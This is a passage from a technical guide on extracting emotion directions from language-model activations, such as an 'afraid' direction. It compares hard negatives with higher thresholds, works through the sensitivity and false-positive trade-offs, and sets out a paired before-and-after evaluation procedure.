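Hard negatives are texts that share a trigger with the emotional texts but not the emotion, such as calm safety manuals full of danger words. Subtracting their average activation from that of the fearful stories cancels the effect of the vocabulary they share. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), which studies detectors of hidden malicious instructions, recommends that negatives match the positives in everything the detector should ignore and differ only in the target. Without such negatives, the standard detector flagged at least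 70% of the texts in each of three harmless groups.

To compare the costs, take an "afraid" direction with a gap of 2.08 standard deviations between fearful and neutral text, Hollowell's median. Suppose that danger words alone raise the reading by 0.6. Split the difference between fearful and neutral text into a vocabulary part of length $w$ and a perpendicular part of length $f$ that represents the fear itself. Then

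$$\sqrt{f^2 + w^2} = 2.08, \qquad \frac{w^2}{\sqrt{f^2 + w^2}} = 0.6$$

which gives $w \approx 1.12$ and $f \approx 1.75$. Ideal hard negatives remove $w$ and leave $f$. The table assumes normal curves with the same spread in every direction.

| | False positive rate, neutral text | False positive rate, danger words without fear | Sensitivity, fear with danger words | Sensitivity, fear without danger words |
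|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No repair** | 1% | 4.2% | 40% | 20% |
| **Higher threshold** | 0.2% | 1% | 20% | 7% |
| **Hard negatives** | 1% | 1% | 28% | 28% |

Raising the threshold and adding hard negatives both reduce the error rate on danger words to 1%. The higher threshold cuts sensitivity by at least half, but it also reduces errors on neutral text to about a sixth of their previous level. Hard negatives reduce sensitivity less, and they improve the detection of fear in passages without danger words, because the direction no longer gives weight to vocabulary that those passages lack.

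#### When hard negatives remove part of the emotion

The calculation favors hard negatives because it assumes that the vocabulary and the fear are perpendicular. In a harder case, Tagliabue and colleagues built a pain direction by subtracting the average of control sentences that included fear and other negative emotions. The result had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion. Barenholtz notes that in the second version of the Tagliabue paper, directions built against a neutral baseline have similarities of 0.58 and 0.77.

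Pain and negative emotion therefore have a lot in common, and the controls removed most of what they share. Completely removing a component with a cosine similarity of 0.77 would take away 59% of the direction's squared length. Removing this shared part is sensible for telling pain from grief but a poor choice for detecting as much pain as possible, because pain is normally unpleasant. The low similarities are also not evidence that the direction is specific to pain, since they result largely from how it was built.

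Another way to get close matches is to compare two responses to the same scenario. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) describes a method that subtracts a neutral response from an emotional one, then removes the top principal components of these differences on the assumption that they reflect the task. The differences also contain the emotion, so removing the top components might remove some of it.

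Keeman's vignettes and their neutral versions could also supply matched pairs. However, Keeman notes that scenes of admiration and amazement are inherently engaging and their neutral versions may not be, so a direction built from these pairs could reflect interest as well as admiration.

Hard negatives may also reduce false positives only on the kinds of text that researchers thought to include. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested this by adding 419 harmless prompts with security-related language to the training data of text classifiers that detect malicious instructions. False positives disappeared on similar, template-like prompts but largely remained on harmless prompts from outside sources. The effect may differ in size for emotion directions, which are much simpler than fine-tuned classifiers, but the test texts should still come from a different source than the hard negatives.

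### A before-and-after test

The following procedure measures both the gain and the loss:

1. Set aside three groups of test texts: neutral passages, passages with trigger words but no emotion, and passages that express the emotion. None of their sources, authors or templates should appear in the texts used for extraction, cleaning or setting thresholds.
2. Build every version of the direction, and write down how much sensitivity is acceptable to lose.
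3. Set a separate threshold for each version on the same neutral reference texts. Cleaning changes the scale of the readings, so an old threshold has no meaning for a new direction.
4. Run all versions on the same test texts, and record which texts each one activates on.
5. Read the emotional passages that activated the old version but not the new one.

Here are invented results for an "afraid" direction:

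| Test texts | Raw | Cleaned | Cleaned, with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 neutral | 21 (1.1%) | 19 (1.0%) | 20 (1.0%) |
| 1,000 with danger words, no fear | 62 (6.2%) | 58 (5.8%) | 17 (1.7%) |
| 400 that express fear | 212 (53%) | 288 (72%) | 264 (66%) |

The neutral row hardly changes because the thresholds keep it near 1%. Cleaning raises sensitivity, as the last row shows, but barely affects errors on the danger words. Hard negatives remove most of those errors but lower sensitivity by 6 percentage points.

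Since every version runs on the same texts, the comparison should be paired. If $b$ texts stop activating the direction and $c$ texts start, out of $n$, the change in the rate and its standard error are

$$\frac{b - c}{n}, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose that 40 fearful passages stop activating the direction when the hard negatives are added, and 16 start. The net loss is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.4 to 9.6. If most of the 40 passages are about quiet dread, the hard negatives probably removed part of what makes a passage fearful. If the 40 passages have nothing in common, the loss is more likely to be noise near the threshold.

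Whether hard negatives are worth the lost sensitivity depends on the corpus. If 2% of passages express fear and another 5% have danger words without fear, hard negatives raise precision only from 55% to 57%, which hardly justifies the loss. In a collection of accident reports where half the passages have danger words without fear, they raise precision from 30% to 50%.
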